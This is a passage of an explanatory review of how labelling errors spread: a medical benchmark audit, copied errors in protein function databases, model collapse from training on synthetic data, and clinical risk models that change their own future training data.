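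The audit examined only questions that both models had failed, so those 19 do not measure how many labels in the Verified version are wrong. A wrong label that either model matched would have counted as a success, which could easily happen because the formulas given to the models came from the benchmark's own code. Krohn-Grimberghe scored the answers with corrected calculators where possible, but any fault that remained in both the formula and the label would have raised the score. The decisions about the last 58 failures also drew on GPT-5.2-Thinking's assessment of its own answers, so the model under test influenced which of its failures were attributed to errors in the labels.

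## Copied errors in protein function databases

Each wrong label in MedCalc-Bench affected one question. In protein databases, programs copy labels from one entry to another, so a single mistake can spread to many entries, and later programs can copy it from any of them.

These labels, called *annotations*, describe what a protein does. Many proteins are enzymes, which speed up chemical reactions. An enzyme's annotation often includes an *EC number*, a four-number code that runs from the general type of reaction to details such as the exact substance the enzyme acts on.

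Laboratories can determine the functions of only a tiny fraction of the proteins found by sequencing. UniProtKB, the most widely used database of protein functions, had about 200 million entries in January 2026, according to Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder's *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* (2026). UniProt planned to remove 59 million of them, mainly to reduce redundancy. Experts review the entries in a small section called Swiss-Prot, and programs annotate the rest, called TrEMBL.

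### How a new protein gets its function

In the usual method, annotation by similarity, a program finds an annotated sequence that closely matches the new one and copies its annotation. This often works because similar proteins usually descend from a common ancestor and may have kept its function. Some programs instead compare the new sequence with a statistical model of a whole protein family. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) gives a protein the family's name only if its score against the model is above a set cutoff.

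Proteins with similar sequences can have different functions. After a gene is duplicated, one copy may take on a new function while most of its sequence stays the same. Genes related in this way are called *paralogues*, and a difference of a few amino acids between the enzymes they encode can change which reaction each one catalyses.

Two proteins may also share only one of their parts. Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, describe how one database gave the name of an enzyme, IMP dehydrogenase, to proteins that resembled it. Some lacked the part specific to that enzyme and had only another part that often accompanies it. The wrong name spread to three other databases.

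Once a new entry is annotated, later sequences that match it can be given the same annotation. In *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025) call this *transitive annotation* and think it is common because programs assigned most of the labels. They cite a 2017 count in which only about 7,000 of 214,000 UniProt proteins with unique EC numbers had annotations based on experiments.

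A repeated spelling mistake can be evidence of copying. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* reports 99 protein entries with the word "Putaitve" instead of "Putative". Of these, 62 fall into eight families of similar sequences, as one would expect if programs had copied the misspelling from one similar sequence to another.

Wrong functions are harder to trace, but *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* (2007) traced one to its source. A protein closely resembled a Swiss-Prot entry with the wrong EC number, 1.4.1.4, which led a classifier to favour that number for the protein too. The publication behind the entry showed that the entry's number should have been 1.4.1.3. After the researchers corrected the entry, the classifier gave the protein the right number.

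### How errors percolate

Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005), in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, call the spread of such errors *percolation*. Their probability model, published in 2002, describes *chains of misannotation*, in which a wrong function is copied from one entry to the next. They applied the model first to a simple database and later to databases with several levels, to see how quality differs between the levels.

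A simplified illustration, which is not the published model, shows why long chains matter. Suppose a share v of entries comes from experiments and is always correct. Every other entry copies a randomly chosen existing entry, and copying turns a correct annotation into a wrong one with probability e. If a share x of the existing entries is wrong, the next entry will be wrong with probability

(1 − v)[x + (1 − x)e].

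For this to happen, the entry must be a copy (1 − v), and either its source is wrong (x) or the source is right and the copying fails ((1 − x)e). The error rate settles when new entries are wrong as often as existing ones, which means that this expression equals x. Solving for x gives the long-run error rate:

x = (1 − v)e / (1 − (1 − v)(1 − e)).

If each copy has a 5% chance of introducing an error, the long-run error rate is 71% when 2% of entries come from experiments and 17% when 20% do. The average entry is 49 copies away from an experiment in the first case and four in the second.

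However, a database can take a very long time to reach its long-run state. The table shows a database that starts with only correct entries and grows to 1,000 times its original size, again with a copying error of 5%.

| Share of new entries from experiments | Wrong after 1,000-fold growth | Wrong in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 27% | 71% |
| 5% | 24% | 49% |
| 20% | 13% | 17% |

The illustration assumes that experiments are never wrong, that every copy is equally risky, that copying never turns a wrong annotation into a right one, and that nobody corrects errors. Real programs look for the most similar entry instead of a random one, and some copy only from well-supported entries. If 2% of entries came from experiments and the rest were copied directly from those, with 5% of copies failing, only 4.9% of all entries would be wrong. In practice, more than 5% of these copies would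 fail, because the nearest experimental entry is often a distant relative.

### Measured error rates

*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes et al., 2009) checked 7,255 sequences that four databases had assigned to 37 enzyme families whose functions were well established by experiments. A sequence failed if it did not match the family's known patterns, lacked amino acids that the reaction requires, or scored too low to be counted as a member.

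In Swiss-Prot, which is curated by hand, close to 0% of the annotations were wrong for most protein families. The other three databases were TrEMBL, GenBank NR (a large sequence archive) and KEGG (which covers metabolic pathways), and their average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across six groups of related families. For 10 of the 37 families studied, more than 80% of the annotations were wrong in at least one database.

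The three poorer databases often had nearly the same error rate, such as 24%, 22% and 22% for one group. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the databases share many sequences with the same annotations. The later laboratory evidence is more convincing, because when other researchers characterised 27 of the sequences, their results agreed with the study's classification in 26 cases.

About 85% of the errors in NR were *overpredictions*, annotations more specific than the evidence allowed. Often the protein belonged to the broad group but had the name of the wrong family within it. Schnoes and colleagues chose groups in which similar enzymes carry out different reactions, which makes copying annotations especially risky, so their error rates do not apply to proteins in general.

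Schnoes and colleagues also sorted the NR sequences by the year they were submitted. Almost none of those from 1993 were misannotated, compared with about 40% of those from 2005. This fits the idea that errors accumulate, but the later sequences may also have come from less familiar organisms, with fewer close matches to copy annotations from. When the researchers looked again at 111 of the wrong annotations, the function had been corrected in only three.

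Jones and colleagues estimated error rates without deciding which annotations were wrong. They used the Gene Ontology (GO), a standard vocabulary for describing what genes and proteins do, and worked with annotations that human curators had approved. Their method had three steps:

1. They matched each protein with a similar one and measured the share of the second protein's GO terms that the first also had.
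2. They added errors at known rates and measured how fast this share fell.
3. They estimated what the share would be with no errors, and calculated how many errors would explain the gap between that figure and the real data.

For annotations that curators had based on sequence similarity, the share was 0.305 in the real data and an estimated 0.442 without errors. The share fell by 0.0282 for every 10 percentage points of added error, so the difference of 0.137 corresponds to an error rate of 49%. The same method gave error rates of 13% to 18% for annotations made without sequence similarity, and 28% to 30% overall.

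These estimates depend heavily on the error-free figure, which nobody can observe. Jones and colleagues calculated it in two ways, one of which treats Swiss-Prot's annotations as perfect. The two results were almost identical for the similarity-based annotations, though both could be inaccurate. "Error" here also includes terms that are missing or too general.

Laboratory tests can settle more directly what a protein does. In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) tested one class of enzymes, the S-2-hydroxyacid oxidases. They took the sequences from BRENDA, an enzyme database that imports its predicted annotations from UniProt, where experts had reviewed only 0.3% of entries as of 2021. They chose 122 of the class's 1,058 sequences to cover its variety and had bacteria produce the proteins. Only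 65 of the proteins were soluble, and the researchers tested these on six substances.

Every previously characterised member of the class belongs to one protein family, whose sequences contain a characteristic segment called a domain. Of the 24 soluble proteins with this domain, 14 were active. The other 41 soluble proteins lacked the domain, and none behaved like a typical member of the class. Six acted on only one of the substances, and the rest were inactive or gave inconsistent results. In further tests, some of the mislabelled proteins carried out one of four other reactions.

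The estimate that at least 78% of the class may be misannotated is based on the share of all its sequences that lack the domain, not the share of assays that failed. It assumes that the untested sequences behave like the 41 tested ones. Some inactive proteins may have folded incorrectly in the laboratory. But 10 of the 24 proteins with the right domain were also inactive, so some annotations in that group may be wrong too.

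The original mistake may have come from an experiment. The scientists who discovered one of the other enzymes wrongly described it as an oxidase, and Rembeza and Engqvist suggest that similar proteins then received the same label. If so, copying labels only from experimental entries would not have prevented the error.

Between the 2017 and 2019 versions of BRENDA, the class nearly tripled, while the number of sequences with the right domain fell by 11. The estimated share of wrong annotations rose from 78% to 87%. The new sequences resembled ones that were already mislabelled, so this is stronger evidence than the trend in NR that errors accumulate. Across all of BRENDA, about 18% of sequences are less than 25% identical to the nearest characterised enzyme in their class. Many of these are probably misannotated, although some may have the labelled function.

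Pop and colleagues argue that database errors seem to have had a limited overall effect on computational biology, because errors cancel out, correct data outweigh them, or follow-up experiments catch them. But those experiments are expensive, and Pop and colleagues add that few researchers have tried to measure the errors systematically. They also describe an enzyme annotation error from the 1990s whose effects lasted more than 20 years.

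### A predictor that repeated common answers

Newer programs learn general patterns from millions of annotated sequences instead of copying the best match. In *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, Kim, Kim and colleagues introduced one such program, DeepECtransformer, which predicts EC numbers. They ran it on proteins of unknown function from the bacterium *E. coli*, and KAIST, the Korean university where most of them worked, announced the discovery of 464 enzymes.

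They tested three of the predictions in the laboratory. One was that a protein called YciO does the same job as its relative TsaC. According to *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025), the microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied YciO more than a decade earlier and knew that this was wrong. *E. coli* cannot live without TsaC even when it has YciO. In a test tube, YciO carries out TsaC's reaction, but about 20,000 times more slowly.

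This led de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues to review the predictions for 453 proteins. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (2025) compares each prediction with databases and published experiments.

| Verdict | Predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Correct, but the function was already in UniProt | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than the existing annotation | 27 |
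| Correct, with support from papers that UniProt had missed | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted by existing evidence | 119 |
| Judged wrong, repeating an EC number given to other proteins | 126 |

The first three rows total 166 correct predictions (37%), and the last two total 245 that conflicted with the evidence (54%). UniProt listed the same EC number for 121 of the correct predictions, and 87% of these numbers were already in the version that supplied the predictor's training data. This is *leakage*, because the answers for some of the "unknown" proteins had been available in training.

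One contradicted prediction was that a protein makes mycothiol, which *E. coli* does not produce. One repeated answer, given for 12 proteins, was "histidine kinase", a common type of enzyme. None of the 12 resembles the histidine kinase families, and experiments had already shown that eight of them do something else.

De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues think that the network falls back on common training labels when it can't find useful information in a sequence. They tested which amino acids influenced its output. In correct predictions, a few amino acids had a strong influence, often ones known to matter for the enzyme's function, but in wrong predictions hardly any did.

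These results reflect a failure of the model and leakage more than inherited label errors. Correct training labels could produce the same pattern, because a network that guesses the most common answer will be wrong about unusual proteins. Some errors may still have been inherited, since DeepECtransformer was trained on TrEMBL's machine-made labels as well as Swiss-Prot's, according to *EC-Bench* (Davoudi, Henry and colleagues, 2026). Training the same network on Swiss-Prot alone would help to measure the effect of the TrEMBL labels, but Davoudi and colleagues could not retrain it for their own comparison because the training code was unavailable.

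The review covered proteins whose functions annotators had mostly been unable to determine, so the 54% is not an error rate for enzymes in general. The count of 119 contradicted predictions is firmer than the count of 126 repeats, because the reviewers judged the repeats largely by whether the proteins belonged to suitable families. Kim and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

### Recording where an annotation came from

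An *evidence code* states how an annotation was made. In the Gene Ontology, for example, the code ISS means that someone inferred the function from sequence similarity. Jones and colleagues used these codes to calculate separate error rates for annotations with and without the ISS code. They advise designers of annotation programs to avoid using ISS annotations as sources where possible, which would keep chains of copied annotations short.

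UniProt attaches similar tags to the statements in its entries. Annotations from HAMAP, a collection of expert-written rules for protein families, carry a tag that identifies the exact rule used. If a rule turns out to be wrong, curators can find the annotations it produced. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, describe a larger rule system, UniRule, which transfers experimentally verified annotations to unstudied proteins, so these copies should be only one step from an experiment.

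The tags help only if people use them, and Pop and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers routinely do so when assembling training data. Databases also rely on the scientists who submit sequences to report the data's origin correctly. A tag such as "inferred by a program" doesn't identify the entries used for the inference, so a correction to those entries may never reach the copies. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* concludes that, for this reason, corrections spread much less easily than errors.

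Researchers can sometimes reconstruct an annotation's missing history, an approach called *inferred provenance*. *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?* (2013) applied it to UniProtKB. If a sentence appears in one entry and later appears word for word in others, the first entry is the likely source. If curators then delete the sentence from the first entry but not from the others, the remaining copies need checking. *On Patterns and Re-Use in Bioinformatics Databases* (2017) found that sentence reuse was common within many databases and detectable between them. Some of the reuse followed patterns that earlier work had linked to spreading errors.

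This works better for sentences than for EC numbers, because two entries can have the same number for independent reasons. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder warn that UniProt's removal of entries may also make the histories of individual entries harder to trace, although the removed sequences remain in an archive.

UniProt now also uses ProtNLM, a language model from Google Research that generates a protein's name from its amino acid sequence. EMBL-EBI's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation* explains that the model names only proteins that the usual automatic systems could not annotate. By 2024 it had named more than 28 million proteins previously listed in UniProt as "uncharacterized", according to Bateman and colleagues. UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022) says that the model was trained on names from both Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL,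 after its developers removed or standardised unsuitable ones. Many of its training labels were therefore machine-made, and it may have learned some of the older programs' mistakes.

UniProt marks the source of each piece of information in an entry. *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* describes how users can trace a statement to a publication, a transfer rule or the algorithm that generated it. Users can therefore tell a name predicted by ProtNLM from one based on an experiment, and developers can leave the predicted names out of their training data.

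Andreea Gane of Google Research, one of ProtNLM's developers, warns in UniProt's article that the model's names can look plausible and still be wrong. UniProt links to two online tools that the Google team made for checking them. One shows the model's confidence in a name and its ten most likely alternatives. The other searches for the name on the protein's own page and on the pages of related proteins. A match is some evidence for the name, but a wrong name will also match if the related entries all contain the same copied mistake.

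## Training each generation on the output of the last

Repeated training can pass on a whole data set's worth of errors at once, whereas copying in protein databases passes on one annotation at a time. In repeated training, a developer trains a model on real reports, uses it to write new ones, trains the next model on those, and so on. Material that a model generates is called *synthetic data*. Two small calculations show why repeated training on synthetic data leads to model collapse even if every model reproduces its training data perfectly.

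### Why rare cases vanish

Suppose 1 in 1,000 chest X-ray reports mentions a certain finding, and a model mentions it exactly that often. The chance that none of 1,000 generated reports mentions it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A model trained on such a batch has no example of the finding, so neither that model nor any later one in the chain will mention it.

Suppose a finding appears in 1 in 1,000 reports, and each model trains on a batch of 1,000 reports written by the previous model. Some batches will not mention the finding and others will mention it two or three times, so its average frequency over many chains of models stays at 1 in 1,000. An increase can reverse in the next round, but a chain that loses the finding never recovers it, because later models have no examples to learn from. After four rounds, about 69% of the chains have lost the finding. Shumailov, Shumaylov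 and colleagues (2024) show in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that if the batches stay the same size, every chain eventually produces only one kind of output. Larger batches delay the loss. With 10,000 reports per batch, the chance of losing the finding in the first round is about 1 in 22,000.

A second calculation shows that the spread of the data shrinks. Suppose a program fits a bell curve to n measurements of heart size, draws n new values from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. The usual fitting method calculates the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) using the sample's own mean. The sampled values lie a little closer to that mean than to the true one, so each round multiplies the variance by 1 − 1/n on average. With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains on average after 100 rounds.

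A standard correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, keeps the average variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero. This happens because the random changes multiply. For example, a variance that falls by 50% and then rises by 50% ends at 75% of its original value. The average stays constant because a few chains of models have huge variances, while the variances of nearly all the others shrink.

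Both processes are slow when batches are large. With 1,000 measurements, four rounds remove an average of 0.4% of the variance. Experiments often show much faster collapse, and one likely cause is how programs generate text. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. Developers often set it below 1 to favour likely words. If one word has a probability of 10% and the only alternative has 90%, a temperature of 0.7 reduces the first word's share to 4.2%. If each new model learns the new frequency exactly, that share falls to about 0.01% after four rounds. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, low temperature eventually leaves a single output.

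### The first wide demonstration

Shumailov and colleagues found model collapse in language models, image generators and simple statistical models. They distinguish *early* collapse, when rare cases start to disappear, from *late* collapse, when the output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety. They attribute collapse to finite samples, models that are too simple to represent the data, and training methods that do not find the best fit.

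In a language test, researchers trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used it to generate an artificial data set of the same size, trained the next generation on that output, and continued for nine generations. They measured each model's *perplexity* on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Training on the real articles gave a perplexity of 34. When later generations received no real articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance degraded only slightly.

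In one example, the researchers gave the models a passage about medieval church towers. The ninth generation continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Penalising repeated phrases did not help, and perplexity doubled. The researchers generated text by *beam search*, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random. This favoured common phrases in every round, adding to the losses from finite samples.

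### Adding data instead of replacing them

Most early studies discarded the old data in each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping the real data and every synthetic batch, which they consider closer to how the internet grows.

One mathematical analysis applies to repeated machine labelling. A first model learns to predict a numerical label from several measurements. It then labels the same cases again, with some random noise, and those labels train the next model. If the new labels replace the old ones, the expected squared error after n rounds is n times the error after the first. If the new labels are added to the old ones, the expected squared error is the first-round error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

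The sum stays small because the batch added in round i makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise moves the model only 1/i as far and adds only 1/i² as much squared error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider an intermediate method that discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic batch each time, and its error grows slowly but without limit.

| Round | Replace, same size | Replace, growing batches | Add to all earlier data |
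| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The bound covers random noise but not systematic error. Suppose each model also shifts its labels by a fixed amount b in the same direction. If each round's data replace the old data, the total shift is 3b after four rounds and 99b after 100. If the new data are added to the old, the shift after n rounds is b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is 1.1b after four rounds and 4.2b after 100. Keeping the old data greatly slows the drift, but it still grows without limit.

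Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested three kinds of neural network. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on short children's stories, starting from scratch in each round. Error on the test stories rose when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the old ones were kept and synthetic stories added. Replacing the data with increasingly large synthetic batches still made the models worse, so the benefit of keeping the old stories did not come only from having more data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so this test measured drift from data that was already synthetic.

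A network that generates the shapes of drug molecules gave similar results over eight rounds. But with photographs of faces, the error still rose when data were added, though much more slowly. The generated faces kept major differences, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. This matters for medicine because a small average error can hide the loss of a rare finding.

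*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound to a wider class of statistical models. But *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that adding data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. It also examines how a program that uses machine-made labels to choose which variables to keep may discard ones that matter before the final model is trained.

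### How much real data is enough

Researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) describes the view that any lasting share of synthetic data causes "a critical degradation". It contrasts this with a result that error does not grow without limit if the share of real data stays above some minimum, and notes that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. A model's error may stop growing yet remain higher than it would be with real data alone, which counts as collapse under the first definition but not the second.

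*Lost in Retraining* (Marsili and Roudi, 2025) shows that a single data point from outside the loop may prevent collapse in a broad family of statistical models. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that researchers believe this could work "in all cases". In the bell-curve example, adding one new real measurement each round keeps the average variance at about two-thirds of its original value, although the centre of the curve drifts. But one real report per round would do little for rare findings, because the 1-in-1,000 finding would appear in those reports only once every 1,000 rounds on average.

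*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies the bell curve when real and synthetic data are mixed without labels to tell them apart, and derives a condition for avoiding collapse even as the real share falls towards zero. But for larger models, *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed shares of real data are not enough to prevent collapse. It adds that filtering synthetic data works only as well as the filter.

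In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that error grows exponentially in their setting without enough real data. They propose that models filter their own output by confidence. As with AlphaFold 2 and the enlarged hearts, this filtering depends on confident answers being correct.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *FORTIFAI* that a trained model gives higher probabilities to its own text than to unseen text, so very predictable words are a sign of synthetic data. Their training method, *truncated cross-entropy*, therefore ignores any word to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 90%, which gives rarer words more influence. Parker (2026) reports in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* that *npj Artificial Intelligence* has published the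 study.

The experiments ran for six stages on small versions of the language models Llama 3 and Gemma 3. At each stage the researchers had the latest model rewrite all the earlier data, then added a fixed amount of new human text, so the share of human text fell from 100% to about 15%. With truncated cross-entropy, the models could train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began. The threshold needs careful tuning because, in a bell-curve simulation, 0.85 greatly delayed the loss of variance but 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit. The study did not test medical text, and the method cannot restore a finding that has vanished from the data.

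### Four generations of medical models

The broadest medical experiment is by He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a first model, generation 0, on real data, then trained each later generation, up to generation 4, on the output of the one before. Each generation started from the same general-purpose model or untrained network, so any decline came from the data and not from training one model for too long. The table shows the main runs.

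| Task | Model | Real data at the start | Change by generation 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write chest X-ray reports | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 216,307 reports | Distinct words fell from 12,078 to about 200 |
| Write general clinical notes | GPT-2 | 790 notes | Distinct medical terms fell from 656 to 222 |
| Write glaucoma notes | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion parameters | 1,000 notes | Distinct words rose from 11,195 to 37,456 |
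| Write discharge instructions for given patients | GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | 9,464 examples | Useful instructions fell from 7.89 to 1.18 per 1,000 words |
| Write reports for given X-rays | R2GenGPT, built on Llama 2 | 9,781 images with reports | Share of reports that were unique fell from 96.2% to 0.9% |
| Generate chest X-rays | A diffusion model | 5,534 images | Distance from real images rose from 22.9 (first synthetic set) to 115.9 |

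Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sample of GPT-2's reports that the researchers checked. On the general clinical notes, the model's perplexity on real text rose from 17 to 787, while the models became more confident about their own output. A developer who tested them only on synthetic text could therefore have mistaken the decline for progress.

A count of distinct words can mislead. In the glaucoma notes, the vocabulary more than tripled, but the new words were mostly irrelevant, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. Models can evidently deteriorate in different ways.

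The test with real X-rays is the closest to repeated labelling, because every generation received the same images and only the reports were synthetic. Performance still declined. The rate of false reassurance, which He et al. define as a report of "no acute findings" when the X-ray shows a critical abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Average sensitivity for five serious findings fell from 80% to 8%.

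The researchers also asked two physicians to correct 100 discharge summaries, four versions for each of 25 patients. The physicians did not know which generation had produced each version. They changed 56.8% of the text in the first version, 65.4% in the second and an average of 87.6% in the third and fourth.

Unlike in the other runs, the first generation in this run trained on real summaries, so the 56.8% shows how poor the system was before any synthetic training. One round of synthetic training added about nine percentage points, which could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the starting figure alone runs from 46.9% to 66.7%. The later increase is much larger and harder to attribute to chance, although the test covered only 25 patients.

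### Contradictions in the study

The study gives two incompatible accounts of pneumothorax, air around the lung. In one, sensitivity falls from 82% to 30%. In the other, the share of all images with a reported pneumothorax rises from 34.2% to 95.2%. Both could be true only if fewer than 7% of the images showed a pneumothorax. The study also gives 95.2% as the share of generation 4 reports that described the image as normal, and a report can't describe an image as normal and also list a pneumothorax.

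The most likely explanation is that a program counted "no pneumothorax" as a pneumothorax. For the sensitivity figures, the program checked for a negation only in the 30 characters before each finding. In a stock sentence such as "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "no" comes 45 characters before "pneumothorax", so the program would miss it. This might also explain why sensitivity for pneumothorax stayed at 30% while it fell below 10% for the other four findings.

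The study also gives two different figures for the share of normal reports in generation 0, 60% and 40.1%. It reports that a combined safety score fell by 70%, but the scores it gives fell from 0.843 to 0.381, which is a drop of 55%.

The main result on false reassurance is also hard to interpret. If 95% of the reports in generation 4 called the image normal, about 95% of the patients with critical findings should have received false reassurance, not 40.3%. The figure might be a share of all reports, including those for healthy patients, in which case it would greatly understate the danger to patients with critical findings. Alternatively, "no acute findings" might be a narrower category than "normal". The labels used to check the reports came from the CheXpert labelling program, which adds its own errors.

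These problems make the exact rates unreliable, but they do not account for the collapse. At first, 96% of the reports were unique, but they became almost identical, and counting unique reports does not depend on detecting negations.

It is unclear how far the result applies to hospitals. The main runs replaced all the real data at once, which is the worst case according to the theory, whereas hospital records mix AI-written notes with human ones. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and even Qwen3-8B is far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The settings for generating text also favoured common phrases. GPT-2 generated its X-ray reports at a temperature of 0.7, choosing only among the most likely words, and R2GenGPT used beam search. Repeating the runs with unrestricted sampling would show how much of the collapse came from these settings.

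### What real data and filtering preserved

He and colleagues tested remedies with GPT-2, using 5,000 chest X-ray reports per round. For the mixed sets, they drew a new sample of real reports each round and filled the rest with the previous model's output. They also tested a filter that kept the synthetic reports most similar to real ones and favoured the most unusual real reports. The table gives the results for generation 4. Perplexity started at about 5.4.

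| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports | Distinct words generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic only | 211.5 | 62 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real, random selection | 8.19 | 43 |
| 25% real, with the filter | 8.09 | 93 |

Mixing in 25% real reports prevented most of the rise in perplexity, but He et al. recommend at least 50% to 75% real data. Perplexity was 6.81 with 50% real reports and 6.21 with 75%.

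The vocabulary results are much worse. Mixing real data with filtering "effectively preserves diversity", according to He and colleagues, but the filtered model used only 93 distinct words. That is more than the 43 from random mixing, but barely more than the 84 from larger synthetic batches, which they count as a failure. They give the starting vocabulary as 3,611 words in one place and 6,025 in another, so the filtered model had lost between 97% and 98% of it.

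It is also odd that random mixing produced fewer distinct words than using no real data. A model that has just trained on 1,250 real reports has seen far more than 43 words. The way the program generated or sampled the text may have limited the count. If so, the vocabulary figures are a poor measure of what the model had learned.

The study did not test the method that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found most effective, which is keeping all the real data and adding synthetic data to it. Among the remedies it did test, the mixed sets stayed at 5,000 reports, and the growing sets contained no real reports after generation 0.

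### Synthetic images in ordinary use

Most medical developers who use synthetic images do so for a single round, usually to enlarge a small collection. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images in Medical Diagnostic Imaging* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies of this practice. Adding synthetic images to real ones improved classifiers' accuracy by a median of 4.3% and their AUC by 4.0%. For outlining organs or tumours, the median gain in Dice score was only 1.2%. Training on synthetic images alone usually gave worse results than training on real ones, with a median fall of 10.2% in Dice score.

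The reported gains may be overstated. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez judged only 60 of the studies to have a low risk of bias, and the studies differed too much for a formal pooled estimate. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a method that did not help. In the experiments by He and colleagues, adding 4,000 synthetic chest X-rays to 1,000 real ones brought no consistent improvement. Replacing 5,000 real images with synthetic ones lowered the AUC for lung lesions by 0.13.

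Newer image generators may reduce the gap between models trained on synthetic images and those trained on real ones, but AUC alone would not show this because it measures only ranking. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) used Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator, to make chest X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs, then trained models only on these images and tested them on real ones. The models' risk estimates and benefit for clinical decisions were not consistently better than those of models trained on real data.

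Synthetic images that look realistic can also differ from real ones in ways that affect training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Bias in Generative Data Augmentation for Medical AI*, found a mismatch in fine detail between synthetic and real images. Classifiers for brain MRI scans, chest X-rays and retinal photographs performed significantly better when trained with corrected synthetic images than with uncorrected ones.

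The choice of images also matters. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) describes an earlier study in which only one of eight mixtures of real and synthetic images gave a higher AUC than real images alone. In another study, pediatric dermatologists accepted or rejected each synthetic image before training. The accepted images improved the classifier more than the full set did, probably because the doctors' decisions added information missing from the generator. The largest gain was for patients with dark skin, but the comparison included only seven of them.

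## Clinical systems that change their own future data

In a hospital, a model's output usually reaches the next model's training data through people, rather than directly as in the experiments on repeated training. A clinician may act on a prediction and change what happens to the patient, or accept a suggested diagnosis and enter it in the record. Either way, the next model trains on data that the first one has altered.

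### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a model predicts which patients will deteriorate and sends an alert when the risk is above 30%. It flags 1,000 patients who each have a 40% risk, so 400 of them would deteriorate without extra care. Clinicians respond to the alerts and prevent half of these cases. The records then show 200 deteriorations and 800 apparent false alarms, but 200 of those 800 patients would have deteriorated without the extra care.

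A model retrained on these records estimates the risk for such patients at 20%, which is below the threshold, so it sends no alerts for the next 1,000 of them. Unless clinicians give the extra care without an alert, 400 of these patients deteriorate. Pooling the records from the alert period with an equal number from before it would give an estimate of 30%, which is still below the threshold.

The labels correctly record that the 200 patients stayed well, but they reflect outcomes with alerts and treatment. Clinicians deciding whom to treat need to know the risk without treatment. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) traces the problem to the old score, which has become one of the causes of the outcome. A new score that replaces it without accounting for this will estimate the risk incorrectly.

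Lowering the threshold can correct for labels that miss a fixed share of all cases, but it doesn't fully work here, because treatment changes the outcomes only of flagged patients. Patients with a true risk of 25% received no alert, so the new model still estimates their risk at 25%. It ranks them above patients with a true risk of 40%, who were flagged and had fewer bad outcomes because they were treated.

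The same records also make the original model look worse when the hospital tests it. Suppose another 100 patients deteriorated without an alert.

| | Without the extra care | In the records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged patients who deteriorated | 400 | 200 |
| Other patients who deteriorated | 100 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 40% | 20% |

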